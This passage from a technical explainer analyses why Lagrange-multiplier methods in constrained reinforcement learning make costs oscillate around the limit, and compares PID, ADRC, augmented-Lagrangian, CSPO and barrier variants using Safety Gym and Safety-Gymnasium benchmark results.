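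The user has to choose a starting value and a learning rate for λ. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, the method is sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, it may violate the limit.

### TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO

TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same λ and the same two advantages, but replaces PPO's clipped update in step 6 with a trust-region step. The step goes in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb), as in CPO, and the KL bound sets its length, so dividing by 1 + λ makes no difference to a full TRPO step. OmniSafe describes adding the multiplier as a minor change to either PPO or TRPO, and applies the same module to several other algorithms.

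*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains a single critic on the penalized reward r − λc. If a state has an expected future reward of 10 and an expected future cost of 5, this critic should predict 7.5 when λ is 0.5, and 5 when λ is 1. Whenever λ changes, the critic's predictions are out of date until it relearns them. With separate critics for reward and cost, the predictions stay at 10 and 5, and only the weight λ changes. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics to avoid this relearning, since λ may change quickly in their method.

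RCPO instead relies on λ changing slowly. Its critic learns fastest, then its policy, then λ. RCPO also trains the critic on discounted costs but updates λ using the original constraint, which may be an average or a probability. PPO-Lagrangian often has a similar mismatch. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the critics used γ = 0.99, while λ followed the undiscounted episodic cost. The λ update can still bring the measured cost to the limit if reducing the discounted cost also reduces the undiscounted one.

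Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The robots ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, with three slightly over the limit. Fixed penalties did worse on most robots. A penalty of 0.1 left Swimmer at 32.8% but restricted HalfCheetah so much that its reward was just below zero, compared with about 1,547 under RCPO.

The name RCPO is now used for more than the 2018 design. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes RCPO as an online scheme for updating the policy and λ that works with any standard policy gradient method, a description that would also fit PPO-Lagrangian.

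### Why the fine is always late

Apart from the floor at zero, the λ update just adds up past errors. After n iterations,

λ = λ_0 + K_I × [ (Ĵ_C,1 − d) + (Ĵ_C,2 − d) + … + (Ĵ_C,n − d) ]

Suppose the cost has been over the limit of 25 for 20 iterations and has now fallen back to it. Each of those iterations added to λ, so λ is at its highest just when the violation ends. The high λ keeps pushing the policy towards caution, and the cost drops well below the limit. λ then starts to fall, but it takes many iterations below the limit to cancel the earlier increases. Even once λ is low enough for the agent to take more risks, it keeps falling until the cost is back at the limit. λ is then at its lowest, so the cost overshoots again.

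Stooke and colleagues identify the update of the multiplier λ as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. A heater that worked this way would still be at full power when the room reached the right temperature. In their example, a DoggoButton1 run with a cost limit of 200, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, and λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They describe this 90-degree shift as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and sometimes a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

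Later work shares this diagnosis. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also treats training as a closed control loop, and presents the classic λ update as a special case of a more general controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the instability is widely recognised even in methods with a single λ, and identifies the multiplier's delayed responses as a problem to correct.

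### A simplified model of the swing

The two-route example is simple enough to work out the swing exactly. This is a simplified model, not a description of any real training run. Let x be the cost minus the limit, and let ℓ be the difference between λ and its equilibrium value, which is 1 in the example. Time t counts iterations. The model has two rules:

dℓ/dt = K_I · x (the fine rises while the cost is over the limit)

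dx/dt = −k · ℓ (the cost falls while the fine is above its equilibrium)

The constant k says how strongly the policy responds to the fine. In the two-route example, the second rule follows from gradient ascent on p, because the slope of L in p is 50(1 − λ). Combining the two rules gives

d²x/dt² = −k · K_I · x

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If the cost starts at its peak, X above the limit, the solution is

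x = X cos(ωt), ℓ = X √(K_I / k) sin(ωt), with ω = √(k · K_I)

and one full swing takes 2π / √(k · K_I) iterations. For k = 1 and K_I = 0.01, that is about 63 iterations. The table follows one swing that starts with the cost 10 over a limit of 25.

| Iteration | Episodic cost | λ | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1 | λ rises because the cost is over the limit |
| 16 | 25 | 2 | The cost keeps falling because λ is high |
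| 31 | 15 | 1 | λ falls because the cost is under the limit |
| 47 | 25 | 0 | The cost keeps rising because λ is low |
| 63 | 35 | 1 | The swing repeats |

In the model, the cost never stops swinging around the limit. Like the run that alternated between costs of 0 and 50, the modeled run meets the cost-rate target but violates the limit half the time. At 30,000 steps per iteration, a 10-million-step Safety Gym run has about 333 iterations, enough for just over five swings in the model.

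A larger learning rate K_I makes the cost swings shorter and smaller. If λ moves 1 away from equilibrium, the cost then swings by √(k / K_I), which for k = 1 is 10 when K_I = 0.01 and about 3 when K_I = 0.1. Stooke and colleagues saw the same tendency on DoggoGoal2, though too large a K_I reduced the return.

This seems to conflict with the advice of Tessler and colleagues, who kept λ's learning rate tiny and let it decay to avoid oscillations. But the model suggests that a tiny learning rate can hide the swings by making them longer than the run. With K_I = 0.000001 and k = 1, one swing lasts about 6,300 iterations, so a run of 333 iterations would end about a twentieth of the way through the first. Its cost curve would look smooth only because λ had barely begun to respond, and a run that started over the limit would stay over it for longer.

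The order of the updates also affects the swings. OmniSafe's list of function calls puts the λ update before the policy updates, as in the seven steps above. The explanatory text on the same page puts it after them, as does the RCPO algorithm, so the policy responds to a value of λ that is one iteration older. When the model is stepped one iteration at a time with k = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the swing keeps a constant height if λ is updated first, but grows by about 37% per cycle if λ is updated last. The effect is much weaker at the tiny learning rates used for RCPO.

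### What the model leaves out

Real training differs from the model in several ways, and some of them make the swings worse.

- **Noisy cost estimates.** The 30-episode average in the earlier example has a standard error of about 5.5. With K_I = 0.01, this noise typically moves λ by about 0.055 per iteration, and with K_I = 0.1 by about 0.55, which is more than half of the equilibrium value in the example. Noise also keeps starting new swings after the old ones have faded.
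- **Delayed critics.** The cost critic learns from earlier policies, so its predictions lag behind the current one. This adds to the delay between a change in λ and a change in behaviour, and delay makes swings grow in the model.
- **Clipping.** PPO limits how far the policy can move per iteration, however large λ becomes. Past some point, a higher fine no longer makes the cost fall faster, so large swings last longer than the formula predicts.
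- **The floor at zero.** λ cannot go negative, so a long period of low cost cannot build up a large credit that the agent could later spend on unsafe steps. In the two-route example, once λ has touched zero, the next peak in cost is at most 10 over the limit.
- **Learning.** The equilibrium value of λ moves during training. As the agent gets better at earning reward, the pressure to take risks changes, and λ has to follow. It rose too slowly for the ant in the 2017 experiments.

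The model also has no friction, and a real problem may have some. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who studied Lagrangian dynamics for general optimisation problems. If f is the quantity to minimise, such as the negative return, and g is the excess over the limit, the parameters θ follow

θ'' + Aθ' + α g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

where α is the learning rate of λ. The matrix A measures how sharply the return and the cost curve as the parameters change, and it acts as friction. If A is positive definite, meaning that the combined objective curves upwards in every direction, the swings die out and the system settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint. In the two-route example, return and cost are both straight lines in p, so A is zero and nothing slows the swing. The objective of a neural network policy curves upwards in some directions and downwards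 in others, so the result gives no general assurance that its swings will fade.

### The average policy and the last one

Ding and colleagues point out that most convergence-rate results for Lagrangian methods concern either the average return and cost of all the policies in training or a mixture of those policies. A mixture policy picks one past policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

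In the two-route example, the mixture over any number of full swings has a cost of 25 and a return of 35, which is the best possible compliant result. The last policy can have any cost from 15 to 35, so a theorem about the average can be correct while the final policy exceeds the limit by 40%. Ding and colleagues object to average guarantees for safety-critical systems because these guarantees conceal oscillation and overshoot in the individual policies. If each policy in training runs for the same number of steps, the cost of the mixture is the cost rate times the episode length. An average guarantee therefore applies to the cost rate, not to the final episodic cost.

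Some proofs do cover the last policy. Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and λ both converge if the learning rate of λ shrinks towards zero relative to that of the policy. To show that the resulting policy meets the cost limit, they also assume that every policy at a local minimum of the cost meets it. RCPO's version applies this assumption to the discounted cost.

These results give no convergence rate, so the policy may overshoot the limit for any finite length of time. Stooke and colleagues add that the slow updates to λ they require may allow many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. The experiments also don't closely meet the conditions. Tessler and colleagues multiplied λ's learning rate by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update, which would lower it by only 0.1% over a million updates.

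Ding and colleagues designed two methods whose final policy provably approaches the best compliant one at a known rate. RPG-PD adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that pulls λ towards zero, so that old errors gradually fade from λ. It is guaranteed to come within ε of the best return and of compliance after on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.1 that is about a million iterations, compared with 333 in a Safety Gym run. OPG-PD updates the policy and λ twice per iteration, once to predict where they are heading and once to correct the prediction. It needs far fewer iterations, but its proof assumes that all optimal policies visit the same states equally often and that an episode can start in any state.

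At the same step size, a plain Lagrangian method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint, while both new methods satisfied it at the end. The guarantee for RPG-PD extends to policies built from a fixed set of features, with an added error term. None of these guarantees covers PPO-Lagrangian with neural networks, clipping and a constant learning rate for λ.

Users could in principle deploy the mixture instead, since a few hundred small networks are easy to store, but it includes every bad policy from training. One run in the earlier table had a cost of 100 per episode for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards. Its last policy meets the limit with a cost of 20, while the mixture violates it with a cost of 28. The mixture would also keep running the half-trained policies that earned little reward. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't help, because the result is a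 new network that need not behave like the average of the old ones. The last policy is a single network that usually has the benefit of all the training, so it is the obvious one to put on a robot, even though its cost depends on where in a swing the training stopped.

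## Changes meant to damp the swings, and what they achieved

Raising the learning rate of λ makes the cost swings smaller but eventually lowers the return, so researchers have looked for other ways to damp the swings. Most of these make the penalty depend on how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, as well as on past errors.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues set λ with PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. At each iteration, the program computes three numbers from the measured cost:

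Δ = Ĵ_C − d (the current excess)

I ← max(0, I + Δ) (the accumulated excess)

D = max(0, Ĵ_C − Ĵ_C,earlier) (the recent rise, or zero if the cost fell)

The multiplier is then

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The PID Lagrangian method reduces to the plain Lagrangian method when K_P and K_D are zero. Suppose K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.1, the cost limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 36 to 40, and the accumulated excess is 60. Then the multiplier λ is 3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 4. If the cost returns to 25 at the next iteration, λ drops to 0.6.

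The rule still needs its integral term. In the two-route example, λ must be 1 for the cost to stay at the limit. With only a proportional term, at a gain of 0.2, λ would equal 1 when the cost was 5 over the limit, so the cost would settle at 30.

The proportional term adds the friction that the simplified model of the swing lacked. With x as the cost minus the limit, and k as the strength of the policy's response to the fine, the model becomes

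d²x/dt² + k · K_P · dx/dt + k · K_I · x = 0

The middle term is the friction. The damping ratio measures how strong it is:

ζ = K_P √k / (2 √K_I)

At ζ = 0 the swings never fade. At ζ = 1, called critical damping, K_P is just large enough to prevent them. For k = 1 and K_I = 0.01, this requires K_P = 0.2. The table gives the model's episodic cost for a run that starts at 35 with a limit of 25.

| Iteration | K_P = 0 | K_P = 0.05 | K_P = 0.2 |
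|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 16 | 25 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| 31 | 15 | 20.3 | 24.1 |
| 47 | 25 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| 63 | 35 | 27.1 | 24.9 |

Stooke and colleagues derive the same effect for a policy with many parameters. The proportional term adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix A, where g is again the excess over the limit. This addition cannot reduce the friction, and it acts only on parameter changes that affect the cost.

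The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still under the limit. In the model, it acts like extra weight on the spring, which slows the climb. The term ignores falls in cost, so it does not slow recovery. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability and leave a rigorous analysis of the gains to future work.

Noise limits how well the damping works. Each iteration in their experiments covered 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 30, the average over 13 has a standard error of about 8, and K_P = 0.2 would turn that into random jumps of about 1.7 in λ. They therefore smoothed the signal with a moving average that gave 95% weight to the old average and 5% to the new value at each iteration. Smoothing delays the response by about 20 iterations. In the model with K_P = 0.2, that delay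 removes most of the damping, so each peak is still about 57% as high as the one before. The delay matters less when the swings are slow.

### The Safety Gym experiments with PID

Stooke and colleagues tested their method on four Safety Gym environments, using PPO and a network with an LSTM, which stores information from earlier observations. They kept the limit of 25 only for PointGoal1. The limit was 50 for CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and up to 200 for DoggoButton1, which allows the robot to be unsafe on as many as 20% of its steps. In each environment they ran the plain method (K_P = 0) and proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 over a wide range of integral gains (K_I), with four runs per setting.

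The paper scores violations by cost regret, summed over training iterations. The proportional term lowered this score in all four environments when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. The paper shows the scores only as plots, so other groups cannot easily compare their results with them.

A high K_I alone is a poor solution. On DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, K_I = 0.1 removed the cost swings without a proportional term, but it lowered the return. The weight on the cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, so the agent could not learn steadily from the reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high. On DoggoGoal2, the method reached combinations of high return and low regret that the plain method did not reach at any K_I.

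In a test of the derivative term, the cost limit was raised midway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less.

Gains that suit one task may not suit another, because the right λ depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ and all three gains must also grow tenfold to reproduce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, this made training nearly identical for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Their main experiments did not use the rescaling.

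"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" claims a new state of the art over the Safety Gym results of Ray and colleagues. That claim is hard to check, since the networks and three of the four cost limits differed. The paper's comparison with the plain Lagrangian method is better evidence, because both versions ran on the same code and network.

### Moving the target: ADRC

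*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering. It changes the PID rule in two ways.

First, the controller does not aim for the limit d straight away. It follows a moving target r that starts at the current cost and settles smoothly at d. If the cost starts at 60 and is neither rising nor falling, the target after t iterations is

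r = d + (60 − d)(1 + c·t) e^(−c·t)

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the target is about 51 after 10 iterations, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. A cost of 60 at the start therefore no longer drives λ up sharply. In return, the method tolerates violations early in training on purpose.

Second, the program estimates the disturbance, meaning every influence on the cost that the controller does not model, such as noise and the agent's own learning. It then adjusts λ to cancel that influence. After some algebra, the rule turns out to be a PID rule again, with r in place of d, a small correction for the curvature of r, and gains

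K_P = a + ωb, K_I = ωa, K_D = b + ω

The user chooses the gains a and b, and ω sets how fast the disturbance estimate reacts. The program computes ω during training from recent changes in the cost. With the default values a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, an ω of 1 would give K_I = 0.1, ten times the integral gain of the PID baseline in the experiments. Part of any improvement could therefore come from higher gains, which a PID user could also choose.

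The experiments used OmniSafe with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. They tested PPO, TRPO and two off-policy methods, DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience, on four tasks for each of three robots (Ant, Car and Racecar). The table shows PPO on four of the twelve tasks. Each cell gives the share of training episodes over the limit, then the average cost during training.

| Task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
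|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90%, 84 | 85%, 69 | 50%, 34 |
| CarCircle | 47%, 34 | 53%, 31 | 21%, 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58%, 36 | 71%, 50 | 47%, 29 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate on all twelve tasks with PPO, but its average cost during training was still above the limit on three of the four tasks in the table. It helped much less with the off-policy methods. On RacecarButton with DDPG, ADRC violated the limit in 85% of episodes, compared with 76% for the plain method.

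ADRC avoids some violations by keeping the cost well below the limit, where it can swing widely without crossing, rather than by damping the swings. On the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39% under PID to 1%, but its return was about 25% lower. Its average cost was 12, less than half the limit, compared with 24 for PID. On Swimmer with TRPO, however, ADRC had both fewer violations and a higher return than PID.

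The choice of a still matters a lot, although the paper argues that its automatic ω spares users the trial and error of tuning. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate was 20% for a = 0.01, 33% for a = 0.1 and 70% for a = 1. Removing the two changes one at a time gave violation rates of 54% and 65%, compared with 33% for the full method and 79% for PID, so both changes seem to help. The main text and the appendix differ on which rate belongs to which change, so it is unclear whether the moving target or the adaptive gain matters more.

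### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the excess to the ordinary Lagrangian. With g for the excess and ρ for the strength of the penalty, the weight on the cost becomes

max(0, λ + ρg)

This acts as a proportional term, with ρ in the role of K_P. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and a cost limit of 25, the penalty weight is 2 at a cost of 30, 1 at the limit, and 0 at 20 or below. The penalty therefore starts to restrain the agent before its cost reaches the limit.

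In practice, the quadratic penalty differs from PID mainly in timing. PID fixes λ once per iteration, while the penalty can change as the policy moves during the passes over one batch. Stooke and colleagues see a drawback in the penalty, which also adds a term that depends on the cost's curvature and can reduce the damping instead of increasing it.

APPO (augmented proximal policy optimization, 2023) adds the quadratic penalty to PPO. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) credit it with damping the cost swings, but object that in augmented Lagrangian methods the same ρ usually sets both the strength of the penalty and the speed at which λ grows. A value large enough to correct violations quickly can therefore make λ grow too fast and bring the oscillations back, so users have to tune ρ for each task.

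### Scaling the correction to the slope: CSPO

Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, also adds a quadratic penalty, but only while the policy is over the limit, and with a strength that depends on how steeply the cost responds to the policy's parameters. The weight on the cost is

λ + α · max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the cost gradient. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove.

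Suppose the cost is 10 over the limit and α = 0.3, so the aim is to reduce the cost by 3. The extra weight is this target divided by the squared length of the gradient, which gives 3 / 2² = 0.75 for a gradient of length 2 and 3 / 5² = 0.12 for a gradient of length 5. The parameters move by the weight times the gradient, so the predicted fall in cost is the weight times the squared gradient length, which is 3 in both cases. A fixed weight would reduce the cost too much where the gradient is large and too little where it is small.

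In the simplified model, the friction is the product of K_P and k, and k grows with the square of the gradient's length. CSPO divides by that square, so its friction is the same whether the cost is steep or flat. The correction is zero for a policy that meets the constraint, and Belouadah and colleagues use this to prove that their problem has the same candidate solutions as the original one. They name noisy cost gradients as a weakness, so the program limits and smooths the scaling factor.

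CSPO was compared with 11 other methods in OmniSafe on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with navigation and five with velocity limits, using 5 seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. Its final cost was below the limit on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. On PointGoal, its return was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian.

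CSPO did less well on HalfCheetah, where its return was about 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, compared with 2,871 at 20.3 for FOCOPS and 2,798 at 24.2 for PID. It left almost 40% of the allowed cost unused. The method used a different α for each family of tasks, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for velocity. An alternative that sets α from the size of the current violation was about as safe but did not consistently achieve higher returns.

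### Penalties and barriers: P3O and IPO

Other methods do away with the learned multiplier. P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) subtracts a fixed multiple κ of the excess, and only when there is an excess:

J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

In the two-route example, any κ above 1 makes p = 0.5 the best policy, with a cost exactly at the limit. An ordinary fixed penalty cannot do this. If κ is below 1, the robot always takes the short route at a cost of 50. Users don't know the right threshold in advance, so they have an incentive to set κ high. Belouadah and colleagues ran P3O with κ = 20 and point out that a large penalty also amplifies errors in the estimated gradients. The penalty switches on all at once, so a noisy cost estimate of 26 triggers the full correction, while an estimate of 24 triggers none.

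In one set of experiments on Hopper, P3O met the cost limit with a cost of 24.4 and earned a return of 1,255. CSPO earned a return of 1,692 and PPO-Lagrangian 607.

IPO (interior-point policy optimization) builds a wall inside the limit. It maximises

J_r(π) + (1/t) · log(d − J_C(π))

and the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The weight on the cost is 1 / (t · margin), where the margin is the distance to the limit. With t = 10, the weight is 0.02 at a margin of 5 and 1 at a margin of 0.1. In the two-route example, IPO would therefore settle at a cost of 24.9. A smaller t keeps the policy further from the limit and gives up more return.

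IPO's logarithmic barrier works only if the cost estimate is accurate. A margin of 0.1 below the limit means little when the standard error of the cost is 5. The logarithm is also undefined at or above the limit, so the algorithm needs another rule there. Stooke and colleagues raise the same problem, noting that IPO typically assumes the policy already satisfies the constraint, which a randomly initialised policy may not.

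Belouadah and colleagues found that IPO's final cost exceeded the limit of 25 on eight of their nine tasks, with 34.7 on CarButton and 30.4 on Humanoid. The ADRC paper tested IPO with three seeds on two velocity tasks. On Hopper, the final policy had a cost of 27.6, close to the 27.1 that Belouadah and colleagues measured. During training on Hopper, 52% of episodes were over the limit, but the average excess was small, about 1.7 per episode.

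Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 186 for IPO on Hopper, while the ADRC paper reports 1,216. A difference that large suggests that at least one group ran IPO with poor settings.

EPO, a 2024 penalty method in which a separate network sets the size of the penalty, was too conservative. In runs by Belouadah and colleagues, it ended at costs of 11 to 14 on four of the five velocity tasks, and its return on Ant was 15% below CSPO's.

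### Tests by groups that did not propose the method

Every group in this section reports less oscillation, fewer violations or faster recovery than earlier methods, but in most cases it tuned its own method and ran the older ones at fixed settings. Comparisons among the baselines are more independent evidence, because a group has a reason to show that its own method beats PID and APPO but little reason to favour either of those over PPO-Lagrangian.

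Belouadah and colleagues measured how long each method took to get back under the limit after a violation. They also counted violations after the first 30% of training. These counts must refer to epochs (blocks of 20,000 steps) rather than separate violations, because 112 violations averaging 7 epochs would not fit in a 500-epoch run. Each cell of the table gives the average length of a violation in epochs, then the number of epochs over the limit.

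| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1, 112 | 6.5, 144 | 4.1, 116 | 3.1, 66 |
| PointButton | 5.1, 83 | 5.0, 125 | 5.2, 145 | 3.7, 104 |
| CarGoal | 7.2, 141 | 6.1, 148 | 4.4, 135 | 4.2, 117 |
| CarButton | 11.8, 214 | 12.3, 108 | 5.0, 142 | 4.5, 116 |
| Ant | 14.0, 122 | 8.9, 135 | 4.6, 139 | 5.2, 123 |
| Humanoid | 9.7, 140 | 6.5, 124 | 4.2, 135 | 4.9, 101 |
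| HalfCheetah | 26.3, 110 | 9.3, 118 | 3.2, 84 | 8.2, 40 |
| Hopper | 20.7, 83 | 9.5, 114 | 3.0, 129 | 2.3, 13 |
| Swimmer | 8.7, 28 | 12.8, 116 | 5.2, 25 | 4.4, 20 |

PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, and APPO did so on eight. But PID spent more epochs over the limit than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks, and APPO did on four. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian spent 110 epochs over the limit in about four long spells, while PID spent 118 in about thirteen short ones. PID did produce the damping that Stooke and colleagues claimed, in the form of shorter violations, but it did not reduce the total time in violation.

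A likely reason is that these methods, like CPO, aim for the limit itself, so random errors put about half of their epochs over it, however well they damp the swings. Making violations rare requires a safety margin, such as a target below the true limit.

PID also earned low returns in these runs. On PointGoal, it earned 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's return at a higher cost. On CarGoal and PointButton, it earned less than a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's return. An erratic λ could have caused this, as it did for Stooke and colleagues at K_I = 0.1, or the PID gains may have suited the tasks badly. Belouadah and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

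The ADRC paper adds support for PID. With TRPO, PID had a lower average training cost than the plain method on all eight Car and Racecar tasks, for example 31 against 44 on RacecarGoal. With PPO, its cost was lower on six of the eight, although the average stayed above the limit on all of them and the gaps were often smaller than the variation between seeds. The paper's DDPG and TD3 results for PID are unreliable. The same numbers appear once as CarPush and once as CarGoal, with the labels for PID and the plain method swapped, which reverses the comparison.

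The evidence for the two newest methods comes from their own authors. Belouadah and colleagues did not use ADRC as a baseline, and the ADRC paper did not test APPO or CSPO, so neither paper shows which of the two damps the swings better.

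## Whether trained policies end up within the limit

The papers that introduced the benchmark suites allow broader comparisons than papers that propose a single method, because each tests several known methods on many tasks with the same limit. The benchmark teams were not entirely neutral, since Achiam, who co-led Safety Gym, had co-invented CPO, and members of the Safety-Gymnasium team helped develop CUP. However, neither method performed best in its inventors' tests. The results below are for finished policies, and costs during training can be quite different.

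### The Safety Gym baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 Safety Gym environments that have a constraint. PPO and TRPO, which do not use the cost, served as a reference, while PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of 25. Each algorithm ran with three seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with the Doggo robot. They tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand and caution that the results may not be the best each class can achieve.

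Each table cell gives the final return divided by plain PPO's, then the normalised violation, which is the excess over the limit divided by PPO's excess.

| Robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552, 1.065 | 0.000, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 |
| All 18 tasks | 0.784, 0.593 | 0.240, 0.026 | 0.331, 0.018 |

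CPO achieved 78% of PPO's return but still had more than half of PPO's excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return.

An average violation of 0.026 doesn't mean that every PPO-Lagrangian policy stayed within the limit. The measure ignores any margin below the limit, so a method whose runs scatter evenly around 25 still gets a score above zero. The average could also come from a single bad task, since 17 tasks with no violation and one at 0.47 would give 0.026. Ray and colleagues say only that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" enforce the constraints.

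The Lagrangian methods gave up return to reduce violations, and they gave up more on the more crowded level 2 tasks. From the nine level 1 tasks to the nine level 2 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 to 0.126 of PPO's, and TRPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.509 to 0.153 of PPO's. Their violations stayed below 0.035 at both levels.

CPO's violation fell from 0.757 at level 1 to 0.428 at level 2, but this is not clear evidence of safer behaviour. Violation is measured relative to plain PPO's cost, which is much higher at level 2, so the same excess over the limit gives a smaller value.

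The Doggo results show most clearly that a policy can meet the limit without learning the task. Plain PPO learned to walk the four-legged robot to its goals. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit almost perfectly but earned no return, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's return. CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO did and earned about half as much return. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained methods struggle to learn safe locomotion.

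One possible reason is that the robot runs into hazards before it has learned to earn much reward, so the multiplier λ rises and discourages it from moving at all. Ray and colleagues didn't test this. Doggo can learn to walk under a constraint, though. On Safety-Gymnasium's two DoggoCircle tasks, where the robot only has to stay inside a marked area, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% and 77% of PPO's return at costs of 14 and 12. The difficulty seems to come from learning to walk and avoid scattered obstacles at the same time.

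### Forty-six tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues give the final return and cost of plain PPO and eight constrained methods on the 40 navigation tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle at two levels for each of five robots) and the six single-agent velocity tasks. The paper does not report how often each method met the limit, so the counts in the next table come from comparing each of its final costs with 25. The normalised costs it lists for the velocity tasks and the level 1 navigation tasks give the same counts.

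The last two columns show how much the results depend on the exact threshold. One counts tasks with a cost of 30 or less, which allows an overshoot of up to 20%, and the other counts tasks with a cost above 50, twice the limit. The PID row is for PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, which the paper calls CPPO-PID.

| Method | Navigation (of 40) | Velocity (of 6) | Total (of 46) | Cost of 30 or less | Cost above 50 |
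|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 5 | 30 | 34 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19 | 4 | 23 | 28 | 6 |
| PCPO | 17 | 6 | 23 | 26 | 8 |
| CUP | 17 | 6 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| RCPO | 16 | 6 | 22 | 29 | 6 |
| PID | 16 | 6 | 22 | 27 | 6 |
| CPO | 15 | 6 | 21 | 25 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 16 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 13 |

The counts leave out RCPO on PointPush2 and PID on PointGoal2, so either method's total could be one higher.

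PPO-Lagrangian complied most often, but it still exceeded the limit on about a third of the tasks. The other seven methods are too close together to rank. Raising the threshold from 25 to 30 makes RCPO compliant on seven more tasks, which moves it from fifth place to second, and makes CUP compliant on one more. CUP's failures tend to be large. Its cost was more than twice the limit on 16 tasks, including 163 on PointGoal2 and 155 on CarButton2.

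Across the eight methods, 44 of 48 velocity results (92%) were within the limit, compared with 141 of 318 navigation results (44%). Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained methods keep their average cost within the limit on velocity tasks. That is true of the average over the six tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on Humanoid, with a cost of 60, and PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded it on Swimmer.

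Ji and colleagues link the trouble with the navigation tasks to their randomness. The limit is probably also easier to meet in the velocity tasks because the cost depends only on the robot's own speed, and a robot that has not yet learned to run is too slow to incur any. Returns below PPO's are predictable, because the velocity tasks reward speed and the constraint caps it. Each method earned between 45% and 61% of PPO's return on average. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its return was 45% lower.

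On the eight multi-agent velocity tasks, multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on seven and multi-agent CPO on four. On the other four, multi-agent CPO slightly exceeded the limit, with costs between 26 and 33.

PPO-Lagrangian's compliance on navigation tasks also depends heavily on the robot. On the tasks that Safety-Gymnasium inherited from Safety Gym, it met the cost limit on all six Doggo tasks, four of the six Car tasks and none of the six Point tasks. Its average cost on the Point tasks was 37, which would be an average violation of about 0.20 on Safety Gym's scale. That is about four times the 0.054 that Ray and colleagues measured for Point with their own code and a slightly different robot.

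### Why PID scored below the method it improves on

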